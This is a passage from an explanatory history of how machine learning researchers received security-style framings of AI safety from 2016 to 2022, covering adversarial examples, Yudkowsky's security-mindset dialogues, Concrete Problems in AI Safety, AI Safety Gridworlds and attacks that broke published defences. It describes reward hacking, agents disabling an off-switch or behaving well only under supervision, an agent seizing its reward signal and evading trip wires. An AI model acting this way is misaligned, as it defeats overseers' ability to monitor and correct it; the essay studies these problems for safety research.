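# How Machine Learning Researchers Received Adversarial Framings of AI Safety, 2016 to 2022

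## What it means to treat AI alignment as a security problem

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do what people want. *AI alignment topics*, a note by the researcher Paul Christiano on work he hoped to fund, defines it as building systems that "robustly advance human interests". A system is misaligned if it is trying to do something else.

Engineers usually make software reliable by testing it on the cases it is likely to meet and fixing whatever goes wrong. Security engineers also assume that somebody clever is looking for the case nobody tested. An adversarial framing of AI safety applies this assumption to AI and treats safety as defence against something that searches for weaknesses. Between 2016 and 2022, several writers urged this view on machine learning researchers, who adopted some of it, modified some of it and rejected the rest.

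Security specialists begin with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is and what they want, know and can do. A bank's threat model for a cash machine might describe a thief who wants money, knows how the machine works and can stand in front of it for ten minutes, but cannot enter the branch. A defence that stops this thief may do nothing against an employee with keys, so a claim that a system is secure means little unless it specifies the attacker.

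One form of attack in machine learning uses adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Researchers often use the term more narrowly, for a slightly altered version of an input that the model originally got right. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) uses the narrow sense, as does recent theoretical work such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

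The narrow sense comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, classified a series of altered pictures as ostriches. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% under random noise so heavy that people could barely read the digits. Changes found by search were about a sixteenth as large and reduced accuracy to zero. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found such changes with much less computation. They computed the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel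 to raise the model's error, and moved every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. They argued that networks respond nearly linearly to their inputs, so small changes add up. If an image has *n* pixels and the model's weights have average size *m*, the attack shifts the output by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of pixels although no pixel moves by more than ε. With ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, one digit classifier got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

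### Ordinary paranoia and security mindset

The phrase "security mindset" comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008). Schneier describes a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants by post. A friend was surprised that ants could be mailed, but Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, brought the idea into discussion of AI risk with its post *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, then stated it most fully in two fictional dialogues in 2017.

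In the first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a philanthropist called Amber asks a security professional called Coral why secure software should be harder to write than software that merely works. Coral asks her to picture a program that accepts one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10^100 of the roughly 10^2400 possible inputs. A computer trying a billion random inputs per second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might find one in an afternoon. Amber concludes that the difficulty is facing an opponent who may be cleverer than the programmer. Coral calls this almost right but says "the optimization part" is what matters, meaning that some force is selecting for strange states of the system, whether or not there is a mind behind it. Much of the later argument about AI depends on this remark, because it lets Yudkowsky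 apply security thinking where there is no attacker in the usual sense.

Coral then divides the skill into ordinary paranoia and security mindset, using a file of passwords as her example. The ordinary paranoid imagines a thief reading the file and hides it, or encrypts it and hides the key. But the computer still has to recover the passwords to check them, so a thief can in principle make it do so. A person with security mindset distrusts the assumption that nobody will read the file, and removes the need for that assumption by storing only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can check a new entry against but cannot unscramble. A thief who reads the file then still has no password to type in. Security mindset is the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail, and trusting it only when there is a positive argument that it cannot.

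Coral also gives an example of such an argument. She wants claims that can be checked: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (it is as hard to guess as a random pick from 2^50 possibilities), and no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. She rejects "Nobody can guess the password" because it only restates the hope. The second claim relies on at most one guess per second on each connection, fewer than 300,000 connections at once, and an attack shorter than a month, which together allow just under 800 billion guesses. Even a full trillion guesses against 2^50 possibilities would give the attacker less than one chance in a thousand.

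Outside the fiction, Yudkowsky applies this to AI. Someone had told him that an AI was unlikely to gain power so fast that its overseers would lose control of it overnight. He replied that nobody should have to guess. The designers should have the system measure its own improvement and pause at a set amount until a programmer approves, which is safe at any speed as long as the mechanism works.

The second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is about people who do not think this way. Amber has invested in a firm whose drones will buy and sell goods, and its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to consider security once he has a working prototype. Coral answers that security cannot be added afterwards, and that careful development will take at least two more years or 50% more time, whichever is less. She adds that the same holds for any complex system under "strong external or internal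 optimization pressures". Amber expects Mr. Topaz to reply that he respects computer security as a field but that building drones is a different problem. Several machine learning researchers later said something similar about AI.

### Whether the difference is only one of degree

Amber objects to the division itself, because hashing looks to her like a cleverer version of hiding the key. Coral replies by asking why she does not hide seven keys in seven places. Someone who finds a way to read the disk directly can probably collect all seven, so the thefts are not independent. Extra keys add work for the defender and still rely on the weak assumption, which hashing removes. When Amber presses the point again, Coral concedes that categories are often fuzzy but says the distinction remains whether one calls it qualitative or quantitative.

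An early reader sided with Amber, guessing that ordinary and extraordinary paranoia lie on a continuum and that most insecure software comes from organisations that lack even ordinary paranoia. Coral's reply seems to hold up for defences, because removing an assumption and guarding it are different operations, even if one person may be good at both. Her argument about people is much weaker. She treats security mindset as a rare talent that teaching may never supply, and she supports this with a remark by Schneier and the poor state of internet security. One of the dialogue's defenders, replying to the reader, conceded that Yudkowsky had not given much evidence for this claim.

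Another reader, commenting beneath *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, asked whether lax security is a mistake. Banks, for example, spend something on preventing fraud but tolerate yearly losses to it because those losses are a tiny share of their costs. Coral herself thinks it reasonable to fix faults as they turn up in software that handles no money or valuable data and can't injure anyone. Her case for the stricter method therefore depends on failures being damaging and hard to reverse, and machine learning researchers disagreed about whether this was true of AI systems.

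### An adversary that nobody should build

The dialogues touch on AI only briefly. Yudkowsky compares AI safety with security at length in *AI safety mindset*, a reference page last revised in August 2017, and also says where the comparison fails. An ordinary engineer has to find one design for a bridge that stands up, while a cryptographer has to find one that survives every attack an opponent can think of, and a run of failed attacks is only partial evidence that the next will fail too. Yudkowsky argues that AI safety is like cryptography in this respect because a powerful AI will search hard for whatever scores best by its own criterion, and its designers are implicitly claiming to know what this search will find.

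The comparison with computer security fails because an AI's designers also decide what it searches for, whereas a bank cannot choose what burglars want. Yudkowsky writes that if everything goes well, the AI should not be an adversary at all. If it does become one, and is as far beyond its makers as a human is beyond a mouse, he doubts that any defence would hold. He concludes that designers should never end up facing such an opponent ("The winning move is not to play"), a rule he says has no strong analogue in computer security. The first line of defence is an AI that does not want to do harm, though physical barriers may be worth having as a backup.

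Yudkowsky proposes checking whether an AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything, which he calls the Omni Test. If it would, the design is wrong, even when the builders are sure that the AI lacks that power. Such a system is already using computing time to run a search that will hurt people if it succeeds, and he sees no reason to run that search and hope it finds nothing.

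### Three different adversaries

So the word "adversary" covers at least three things in this literature, and evidence about one of them may say little about the others.

The outside attacker is a person who attacks the system, for instance by altering a photograph so that a classifier labels it an ostrich. The attacker is the only adversary in this case, and the model may be performing its task as well as it can.

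The exploiting optimiser is a training or search process that exploits a flawed objective. Yudkowsky's example is AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal that a drive to compress sensory data would lead an AI to do science and make art. Both do help with compression, but an AI could score far higher by setting up devices that encrypt endless strings of zeros and then reveal the key, since data that looked random would suddenly shrink to almost nothing. The process finds the highest available score without anyone intending harm. Some critics objected that such a process is not an opponent, because it does not respond to its designers' defences.

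The misaligned model is a trained system that works against its overseers. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined AI systems that want a great many paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants to flourish. If the systems are much more competent than people, any compromise between the two aims may leave people with very little. Unlike a badly written rule, such a model would have a reason to behave well under inspection and to avoid correction.

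Exploitation of a flawed objective can lead to conflict between a machine and its makers. AIXI, a mathematical model of a general intelligence devised by Marcus Hutter, acts to maximise a reward signal. Hutter imagined programmers controlling the signal to train the agent to do useful things. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal from the programmers.

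Writers have sorted these cases differently. In the Cambridge lecture *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Avin (2018) put accidents under "AI Safety" and malicious use under "AI Security", but listed both adversaries and reward gaming as accident risks. The 2019 post *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* discusses only optimisers more powerful than oneself, a description that fits all three cases. Christiano, who also proposed using red teams to find disastrous inputs before deployment, went furthest in merging the categories. According to *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, he argued that every alignment problem is a security problem and vice versa, because an attacker will probably cause any serious failure before it occurs naturally.

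### Three ways to count errors

The dispute between ordinary testing and the security view is partly about what to measure. Let *f*(*x*) be a model's answer to an input *x*, let *y* be the right answer, and let *D* be the source from which inputs normally come. The average error is the chance that the model gets a normally drawn input wrong:

$$E_{\text{avg}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[f(x)\neq y\right]$$

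The error under norm-bounded perturbation is the chance that an attacker can make the model fail by changing a normally drawn input by no more than a set amount ε. The double bars stand for some fixed measure of size, such as the largest change to any pixel, and the permitted changes around *x* form what mathematicians call a norm ball:

$$E_{\varepsilon} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\text{some } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon \text{ gives } f(x+\delta)\neq y\right]$$

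The worst case over the set *X* of all possible inputs is either 0 or 1. It is 1 if the model fails anywhere at all, with *y*(*x*) as the right answer for *x*:

$$E_{\text{worst}} = \max_{x\in X}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x)\neq y(x)\right]$$

A hypothetical control panel has 20 on-off switches and a valve that should stay shut at every setting. A wiring fault opens the valve at exactly one of the 2^20 settings, which number just over a million. If every setting is equally likely, the average error is about one in a million, but the worst-case error is 1 because the valve always opens at the faulty setting. An attacker who can flip one switch after someone else has set the panel can open the valve from 21 of the settings, or 0.002% of them. With up to ten flips, the attacker can open it from 59% of the settings, and with up to twenty, from all of them.

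Suppose the maker tests a million random settings. On average about one test will open the valve, but there is a 39% chance that none will and the panel will pass. An opponent can instead try every setting, which takes at most 17 and a half minutes at a thousand per second. If the opponent also has a meter that reads slightly higher for each switch in its fatal position, about twenty readings are enough to find the setting that opens the valve. The opponent can then open it every time.

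An attacker's ability to measure the system matters more than patience. In Coral's example, only one input in 10^2300 is bad, so blind search is hopeless however intelligent the searcher is. Her opponent has to understand the system, which means that the weakness must leave some clue. Yudkowsky describes such a clue in password checkers that compare one character at a time and stop at the first mismatch. A correct first letter delays the refusal very slightly, so an attacker who can measure the delay can work out the password letter by letter. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this takes about 208 guesses instead of 209 billion.

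The image findings bore on the security argument because an attacker can use a neural network's gradient to find changes that cause errors, and training on random noise gave little protection against those changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one digit classifier on images with random noise added, at the same maximum size as their attack, and it still got 86.2% of the attacked images wrong. They trained another on images altered by the attack itself, a method known as adversarial training, and its error rate under attack was 17.9%.

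### Machine learning in 2016

By then, machine learning researchers had a standard way to evaluate a method. They took a shared labelled dataset, such as MNIST or ImageNet, trained a model on one part and counted its errors on the rest. Both parts came from the same source, so the count estimated the model's average error on data from that source. Researchers recognised a lower count on a well-known benchmark as progress, and measuring progress this way required no threat model.

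Even the people who discovered adversarial examples reported their results partly as improvements in ordinary test error. Szegedy and colleagues brought a small network's error on MNIST below 1.2% by mixing such examples into training, compared with 1.6% using a standard technique alone. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural data but exposed as a fake elsewhere. They also reduced the average error of their best digit classifier to 0.782%, matching the record for the version of MNIST they used. In their abstract, they mention the improvement in ordinary test error but not the much larger improvement under attack.

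## Concrete Problems in AI Safety (2016): safety presented as accident prevention

In June 2016, six machine learning researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley set out a programme of safety research that their colleagues could pursue with ordinary experiments. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), presented safety as the prevention of accidents, defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that comes from poor design. An accident in this sense requires a designer who had some task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and a system that produced harmful and unexpected results, but it does not require an attacker.

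*Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017) recorded the lead author's reasons a year later. Amodei said he believed most machine learning researchers thought AI safety was about machines that would "malevolently rise up and attack their creators", and that even those who knew better worried about feeding this fear. He was also unhappy that existing safety writers discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI) in terms of utility functions and incentives, which gave researchers little they could act on. His own concern came from speech recognition. A network trained on 10,000 hours of American speech transcribes Americans perfectly but does terribly with a British or Indian accent, without warning that it is failing.

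The paper sets superintelligence aside for a similar reason. Amodei and colleagues wrote that researchers can discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, which can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and they cited critics who had made the same complaint, including the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". But Amodei and his coauthors had not dismissed the long-term risk. Amodei told Wiblin that he saw no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity, though he disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this the likely outcome. OpenAI's announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), which Christiano co-wrote, equates preventing accidents with making AI systems do what people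 actually want, which is close to his definition of alignment.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong, and used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate each kind.

The designer may have written down the wrong objective. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the objective gives the vase no value. The paper calls this a negative side effect. Designers could penalise any change to the room, but the robot would then also resist changes made by other people. They could instead penalise only differences from how the room would look if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot already carrying something heavy. A wrong objective can also lead to reward hacking, in which the robot scores well on the stated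 objective in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes.

Sometimes the designer knows the right objective but cannot check often whether the system is meeting it. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones. It could always get this right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but that would make it impractical to use. The paper calls the problem of learning from only a few such checks "scalable oversight".

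Even with the right objective, things can go wrong while the robot learns. It may put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting with mopping, which is the problem of safe exploration. Or it may learn to clean on factory floors and then use the same harsh chemicals in an office, which is an example of distribution shift.

The treatment of distribution shift shows most clearly what the accident framing assumes. Let *p*₀ be the distribution of the training data and *p*\* the distribution the system meets in use. If the right answer for a given input stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes, designers can estimate the average error in use by re-weighting the training examples:

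$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\left[\text{error}(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,\text{error}(x)\right]$$

Suppose that 2% of the training recordings have an Indian accent and 20% of the users do. Each of those recordings is then given ten times the weight. The resulting estimate becomes unreliable when the two distributions are far apart, and Amodei and colleagues warn that the assumption behind the method can't be tested. An attacker would defeat the method by choosing inputs that rarely occur in the training data, then choosing new ones whenever the designers caught up. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls for a model that often does well on unfamiliar data and can detect when it is doing badly. This standard is sensible when nobody is trying to exploit the model's weaknesses. Amodei told Wiblin that adversarial examples were a related but separate problem, since they involve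 a tiny, carefully chosen change and distribution shift involves a broad one.

### The adversary in the reward function

Near its end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists "security" and "abuse" as related problems, along with privacy, fairness, transparency and policy. Amodei and colleagues distinguish the two in a footnote. Security concerns attacks on a legitimate system, as when a criminal fools a face recogniser, while abuse concerns attacks by a system that a criminal controls, such as a program trained to break into websites. The adversary in both is a person, and the paper leaves both to other researchers.

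"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does, however, open its discussion of reward hacking with a comparison from computer security, in which an agent discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. Attackers use such bugs to make programs do things their programmers never intended. To the agent, the bug is part of its environment, and exploiting it is as valid as any other way of earning reward. Amodei and colleagues give a real example from work on evolved circuits, where a search process meant to produce a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby computer.

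*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists Goodhart's law as one cause of reward hacking. The law comes from economics and holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. A designer might notice that robots which use more bleach clean more, and so reward the use of bleach. Suppose, for illustration, that using *b* litres a week is worth 10*b* − *b*² to the office. Value rises with every litre up to five, so a designer who had only watched robots using between one and four litres would see no flaw in the measure. A robot that maximised it might pour 20 litres down the drain, for a value of −200. Optimisation drives the robot outside the range the designer observed, where the measure fails. Coral made the same point in Yudkowsky's dialogue by describing a force that selects for strange states of a system.

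Reward hacking can also arise from the weakness exploited by the image attacks of 2013 and 2014. A reward for something abstract, such as a tidy room, may have to come from a neural network, and neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. If the network scores certain strange inputs far too high, a learner trying to maximize its score may find them without any human attacker. Amodei and colleagues classify these "adversarial counterexamples" as a form of reward hacking and suggest adversarial training as a partial defence.

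"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses more adversarial language when it proposes remedies. It says that the learner, in some sense, "has an adversarial relationship with its reward function". The learner may be powerful and keeps searching for ways to score highly, while the reward function is fixed and cannot respond. The paper proposes making the reward function an agent too, which would look for situations that the learner rates highly and a human would rate poorly, much as one half of a generative adversarial network learns to catch the other half's fakes. This agent would have to be more powerful than the learner, and the paper leaves open how to ensure that. The learner's continued search also partly answers critics who objected that an optimiser is no opponent because it does not respond to defences. If it continues training after its designers repair a loophole, it will search the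 repaired version as well.

Trip wires are a second idea borrowed from security practice. Designers would plant a plausible weakness that a well-behaved agent should leave alone, monitor it, and stop the agent as soon as it exploited the weakness. This would reveal reward hacking but not prevent it. Amodei and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wire and do something less obvious. Here they are describing a misaligned model, and they come close to doing so again when they note that a machine must compute its reward somewhere physical, and that if a human supplies the reward, the agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person, a danger Hay had already seen in AIXI.

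The other suggestions include using a sandbox to isolate the agent from its reward signal, and combining several reward functions in the hope that the agent cannot fool all of them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concedes that one bad behaviour might fool them all. Coral raised the same objection to hiding seven keys in seven places.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" leaves out outside attackers, treats an optimiser that exploits flaws in its objective as an adversary without calling it one, and mentions misaligned models only in passing. Amodei and colleagues could still call all of this accident prevention because they located the fault in the objective, which the designer can change.

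### A standard of zero successful attacks

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) took the opposite approach, using cybersecurity as the model for all of AI safety. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. His co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, appears to be a joke.

They argue that when ordinary security fails, somebody loses money, privacy or perhaps their life, but the defenders get another chance, which a superintelligent system might not allow. Cybersecurity therefore aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to ensure that there are none. They call safety research at least partly "an adversarial field similar to cryptography or security", and say that a safety mechanism doesn't work if malicious people can defeat it.

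They also say that nobody can meet this standard. Their "Fundamental Theorem of Security" holds that every security system eventually fails, and anyone whose system has not failed should just wait longer. They support it with a long list of picked locks, forged signatures and escapes from prison, and give no proof. The arithmetic of repeated attempts does lend it some support. If each attack has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is

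$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is one in a million, the probability that at least one of a million attacks succeeds is 63%. This assumes that the defenders never learn and that *p* is never zero, which is the point in dispute.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's timeline of AI failures from 1959 to 2016 supports the adversarial view less than one might expect, because it leaves out failures caused by hacking or other deliberate acts. It includes the photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. Amodei uses the same incident as an example of distribution shift, which seems the better description, since the training photographs were mostly of white people and nobody had attacked the software.

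The two papers also give researchers different goals. Amodei told Wiblin that self-driving cars had been 99.9% safe for almost a decade and needed to be 99.999% safe. Reducing failures a hundredfold is very hard, but engineers can measure their progress. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker expected that a superintelligent system would allow only one test run, and concluded that the best anyone could build was a "probabilistically safe system". A field that advanced by lowering error counts could do little with an absolute target that Yampolskiy and Spellchecker themselves considered out of reach.

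### Safety problems as benchmarks

Researchers at DeepMind turned the accident agenda into something like a benchmark in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), pointing to what MNIST and ImageNet had done for image recognition. They built a set of grid worlds, none larger than ten squares by ten, in which an agent moves one square at a time. Each world has a reward function *R*, which the agent receives, and a performance function *R*\*, which the agent never sees and which measures how well it does what the designers want. A world poses a specification problem if the two functions differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same, in which case the agent only has to earn its reward under difficult conditions.

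In one specification problem, the agent gets reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. It can water the plants, or it can put a bucket over its head that makes them all look watered. In another, a supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can tell which. The agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut to the goal if the supervisor is there and none otherwise, though *R*\* deducts 30 points either way.

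Leike and colleagues trained two leading algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each world. Both wore the bucket, and both took the short cut only when the supervisor was absent. A2C also learned to press a button that disabled its own off-switch. Leike and colleagues say these failures were expected, because neither algorithm had any means of knowing about *R*\*. The supervisor result looks most like the behaviour of a misaligned model, and they relate it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it no longer needs to. But the agent had trained many times both with and without the supervisor, and had learned the behaviour that was rewarded in each case. The experiment shows that an agent punished only under supervision can learn to behave well only under supervision, without concealing anything.

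One of the robustness problems includes an explicit adversary. The agent has to pick one of two boxes, and in one of the rooms a "foe" predicts its choice from its past choices and puts the reward in the other box. The best response is to choose at random. A2C learned to do this, but Rainbow instead walked into a wall and relied on the random moves built into its training to carry it left or right. This worked until the training schedule had reduced those moves to 1% of the total.

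Leike and colleagues argue that specification should come first. An agent that becomes more robust earns more reward, so it has an incentive to fix robustness problems, but a faulty reward function gives it no incentive to correct the fault. This argument would make resistance to attack a lower priority. It is a good argument but a limited one, because an incentive helps only if the agent has a chance to learn from it. In one test environment, Rainbow and A2C agents learned to cross a bridge over lava, and the experimenters then moved the bridge by one square. Reaching the goal was worth +50, but after the move Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5, with some agents running straight into the lava. Leike and colleagues also say that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove its absence, a point security engineers would accept.

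In 2018 the DeepMind group added a third category, assurance. The 2019 *Safe Machine Learning* workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, organised its programme around the three categories. Specification meant defining the system's purpose, robustness meant designing it to withstand perturbations, and assurance meant monitoring, understanding and controlling it before and during use. The off-switch problem moved from specification to assurance. Worst-case performance became one topic under robustness, which made an attacker one of several sources of perturbation.

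The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University then used the three categories to introduce AI safety to policymakers, and tied specification to the designer's intentions. In *AI Accidents*, a CSET brief, Arnold and Toner (2021) distinguish accidents from deliberate misuse and describe three ways accidents happen. Yet one of their imagined accidents is caused by a deliberate attack, in which insurgents steal the code of an Air Force targeting system and paint school buses with patterns that the system identifies as enemy vehicles, and 140 children die. Arnold and Toner list this as a failure of robustness. It is an accident for the Air Force, where nobody intended it, but a reader who learned about AI risk from these categories could easily miss that the insurgents would also adapt to the Air Force's response.

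### How researchers received it

Amodei called the early response "extremely positive" in an August 2016 interview (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*). Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic about long-term AI risk, had told a reporter that these were the right people asking the right questions. Amodei thought that earlier doubts had been mostly about vagueness, and that researchers liked having problems they could write papers about. In the trade press, *Google's Top 5 AI Safety Concerns* (Crowe, 2016) contrasted the paper with "doom-and-gloom conversations" about the human race. People worried about long-term risk took it up too, and MIRI recommended it alongside two of its own research agendas.

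This is evidence of goodwill more than of work done, and much of it comes from an author of the paper. A year later, Amodei gave Wiblin a more mixed report from inside OpenAI. The company had about 55 staff, and its safety team was Amodei and Christiano, with a third person about to join. Many colleagues doubted that anyone could usefully work on safety yet. Some who read the team's follow-up research, which trained agents from human judgements of short video clips, said it was just machine learning and did not see its connection to AGI. The Gridworlds and the ICLR workshop are better evidence of uptake, because they show other researchers organising their own work around these problems.

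Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind regarded safety as a normal part of engineering. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, reported his view that making AI robust is as much a part of developing it as keeping a bridge standing is part of designing one. Yudkowsky had used a bridge as an example of engineering that is unlike AI safety. Kohli's comparison implies that safety is everyone's job, but it doesn't account for an adversary.

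### Accidents that the designer's intentions do not explain

Raji and Dobbe (2024) raised a different objection in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper whose newest references date from 2020. They compared three of the five problems with real cases of AI systems in use and found that the causes often lay outside the system.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the operator had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and official investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, but he had come to rely on it and did nothing. Raji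 and Dobbe argue that in both cases a safety mechanism existed and people failed to use it.

Their other cases concern choices made by companies. Netflix released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations and was sued over privacy. The harm to customers came from a trade-off that suited the company, so it is hard to call it a departure from what the designer intended. A cancer centre in Texas spent $62 million over five years on an IBM Watson system that learned from guidelines and journal articles because privacy law barred it from using patient records. Raji and Dobbe say that the system could not adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer in 2018, and that the project closed as a result. But their source for the closure is from 2017, so the drug cannot be the reason. They conclude that safety research should begin from real cases, examine engineering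 practice as well as theory, and give affected people a say in what counts as safe.

Some of Raji and Dobbe's criticism is misplaced. Amodei and colleagues had listed privacy, fairness and policy as separate problems, so the Netflix case is outside their scope. Raji and Dobbe also liken the distracted Uber operator to the absent supervisor problem in AI Safety Gridworlds, but that problem concerns an agent that behaves differently when nobody is watching, and the Uber car did not. The technical failure still mattered even though managers were careless, because the operator's distraction would probably have done no harm if the software had recognised the pedestrian. The accident framing can also cover organisational causes. Arnold and Toner, for example, included competitive pressure among the factors that make accidents more likely.

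The Netflix case still shows a gap in the definition of an accident, which depends on what the designer had in mind and so leaves out harm that a company foresees and accepts. "Security" and "abuse" do not cover such harm either, because both require an attacker. The Uber and Tesla crashes are closer to the concerns of security mindset, since both companies relied on a person to watch the road and neither had made sure that one would.

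## Broken defences, 2017 to 2020: average-case benchmarks meet worst-case testing

In 2016, researchers usually judged a model by counting its errors on held-out images, which estimates its average performance. Anyone who proposes a defence against adversarial examples makes a claim about every change an attacker might make to an image, and an ordinary test set contains none of those changes. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers published many defences that did well in the researchers' own tests but failed when other people attacked them.

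Other fields were used to worst-case claims. In learning theory, Leslie Valiant (1985) and then Michael Kearns and Ming Li (1993) studied malicious noise, where an adversary replaces some of the training examples with whatever will mislead the learner most. Kearns and Li proved that a learner aiming for an error rate of *e* can in general tolerate corruption only in a share of the data below *e*/(1 + *e*), so it cannot rely on reaching 1% error if the adversary controls 1% of the data. Cryptographers let the attacker know everything about a design except the key, and want good reason to believe that no feasible computation will break it. Engineers who use formal verification prove that a program behaves correctly on every permitted input, so they do not have to test a sample of inputs.

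### Training against the worst permitted change

A group at MIT put the worst case into a form that machine learning researchers could train on. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, borrowed it from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics in which they trace such formulas back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Let θ be the model's weights, *S* the set of permitted changes and *L* the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The aim is to find

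$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change to a given image that most increases a fixed model's loss. For a linear classifier, the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014 solves this problem exactly.

A deep network's loss has many separate peaks, so one step is rarely enough. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps. It starts from a random point within the permitted range, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit, and repeats. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they let the attack change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, in seven steps of 2.

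The outer minimization is the defender's problem. The trainer adjusts the weights as usual, but on the altered images instead of the originals, and then searches for new alterations against the new weights. By Danskin's theorem, this reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the worst-case loss measured with PGD still fell steadily during training.

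The method depends on how well the inner search works, so Mądry and colleagues tested the search by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different local maxima with nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, and that a network trained against PGD would therefore resist all such attacks.

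Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step version of the attack. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% on unaltered images. Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly, and 89.3% under attack. Small networks did badly, and some learned to give every image the same label. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" and invited other researchers to attack both networks.

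Mądry and colleagues also said that a small value of the formula would guarantee that no permitted attack succeeds. This is true of the real maximum, but PGD may find only a lower peak. They compared their limit on the attacker with the one in cryptography, where the attacker can run only computations that finish in reasonable time. Their attacker is more restricted, though, because it can use only one family of efficient algorithms, while cryptography allows all of them.

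The adversary in the formula is an outside attacker who receives an image drawn from the usual source and may change it only slightly. The formula averages the damage over images, as the norm-bounded error *E*_ε does, so it is still an average, but of worst cases that are each limited to a small change. It also relies on the gradients and training loops that machine learning researchers used every day, which probably helped them accept it.

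### Thirty-two defences

Most other defences of the period fared much worse. By 2017 some researchers had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all ten.

One detector, a digit classifier with an extra label for adversarial images, caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who did not know it was there. When Carlini and Wagner aimed their attack at the classifier with its extra label, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger. Another detector looked for images unlike the training data. It could not work on CIFAR-10 even in principle, because it rated 80% of the attacked images as more typical than the originals. The best of the ten ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and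 rejected images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one "not completely broken". On CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, though people still could not see them.

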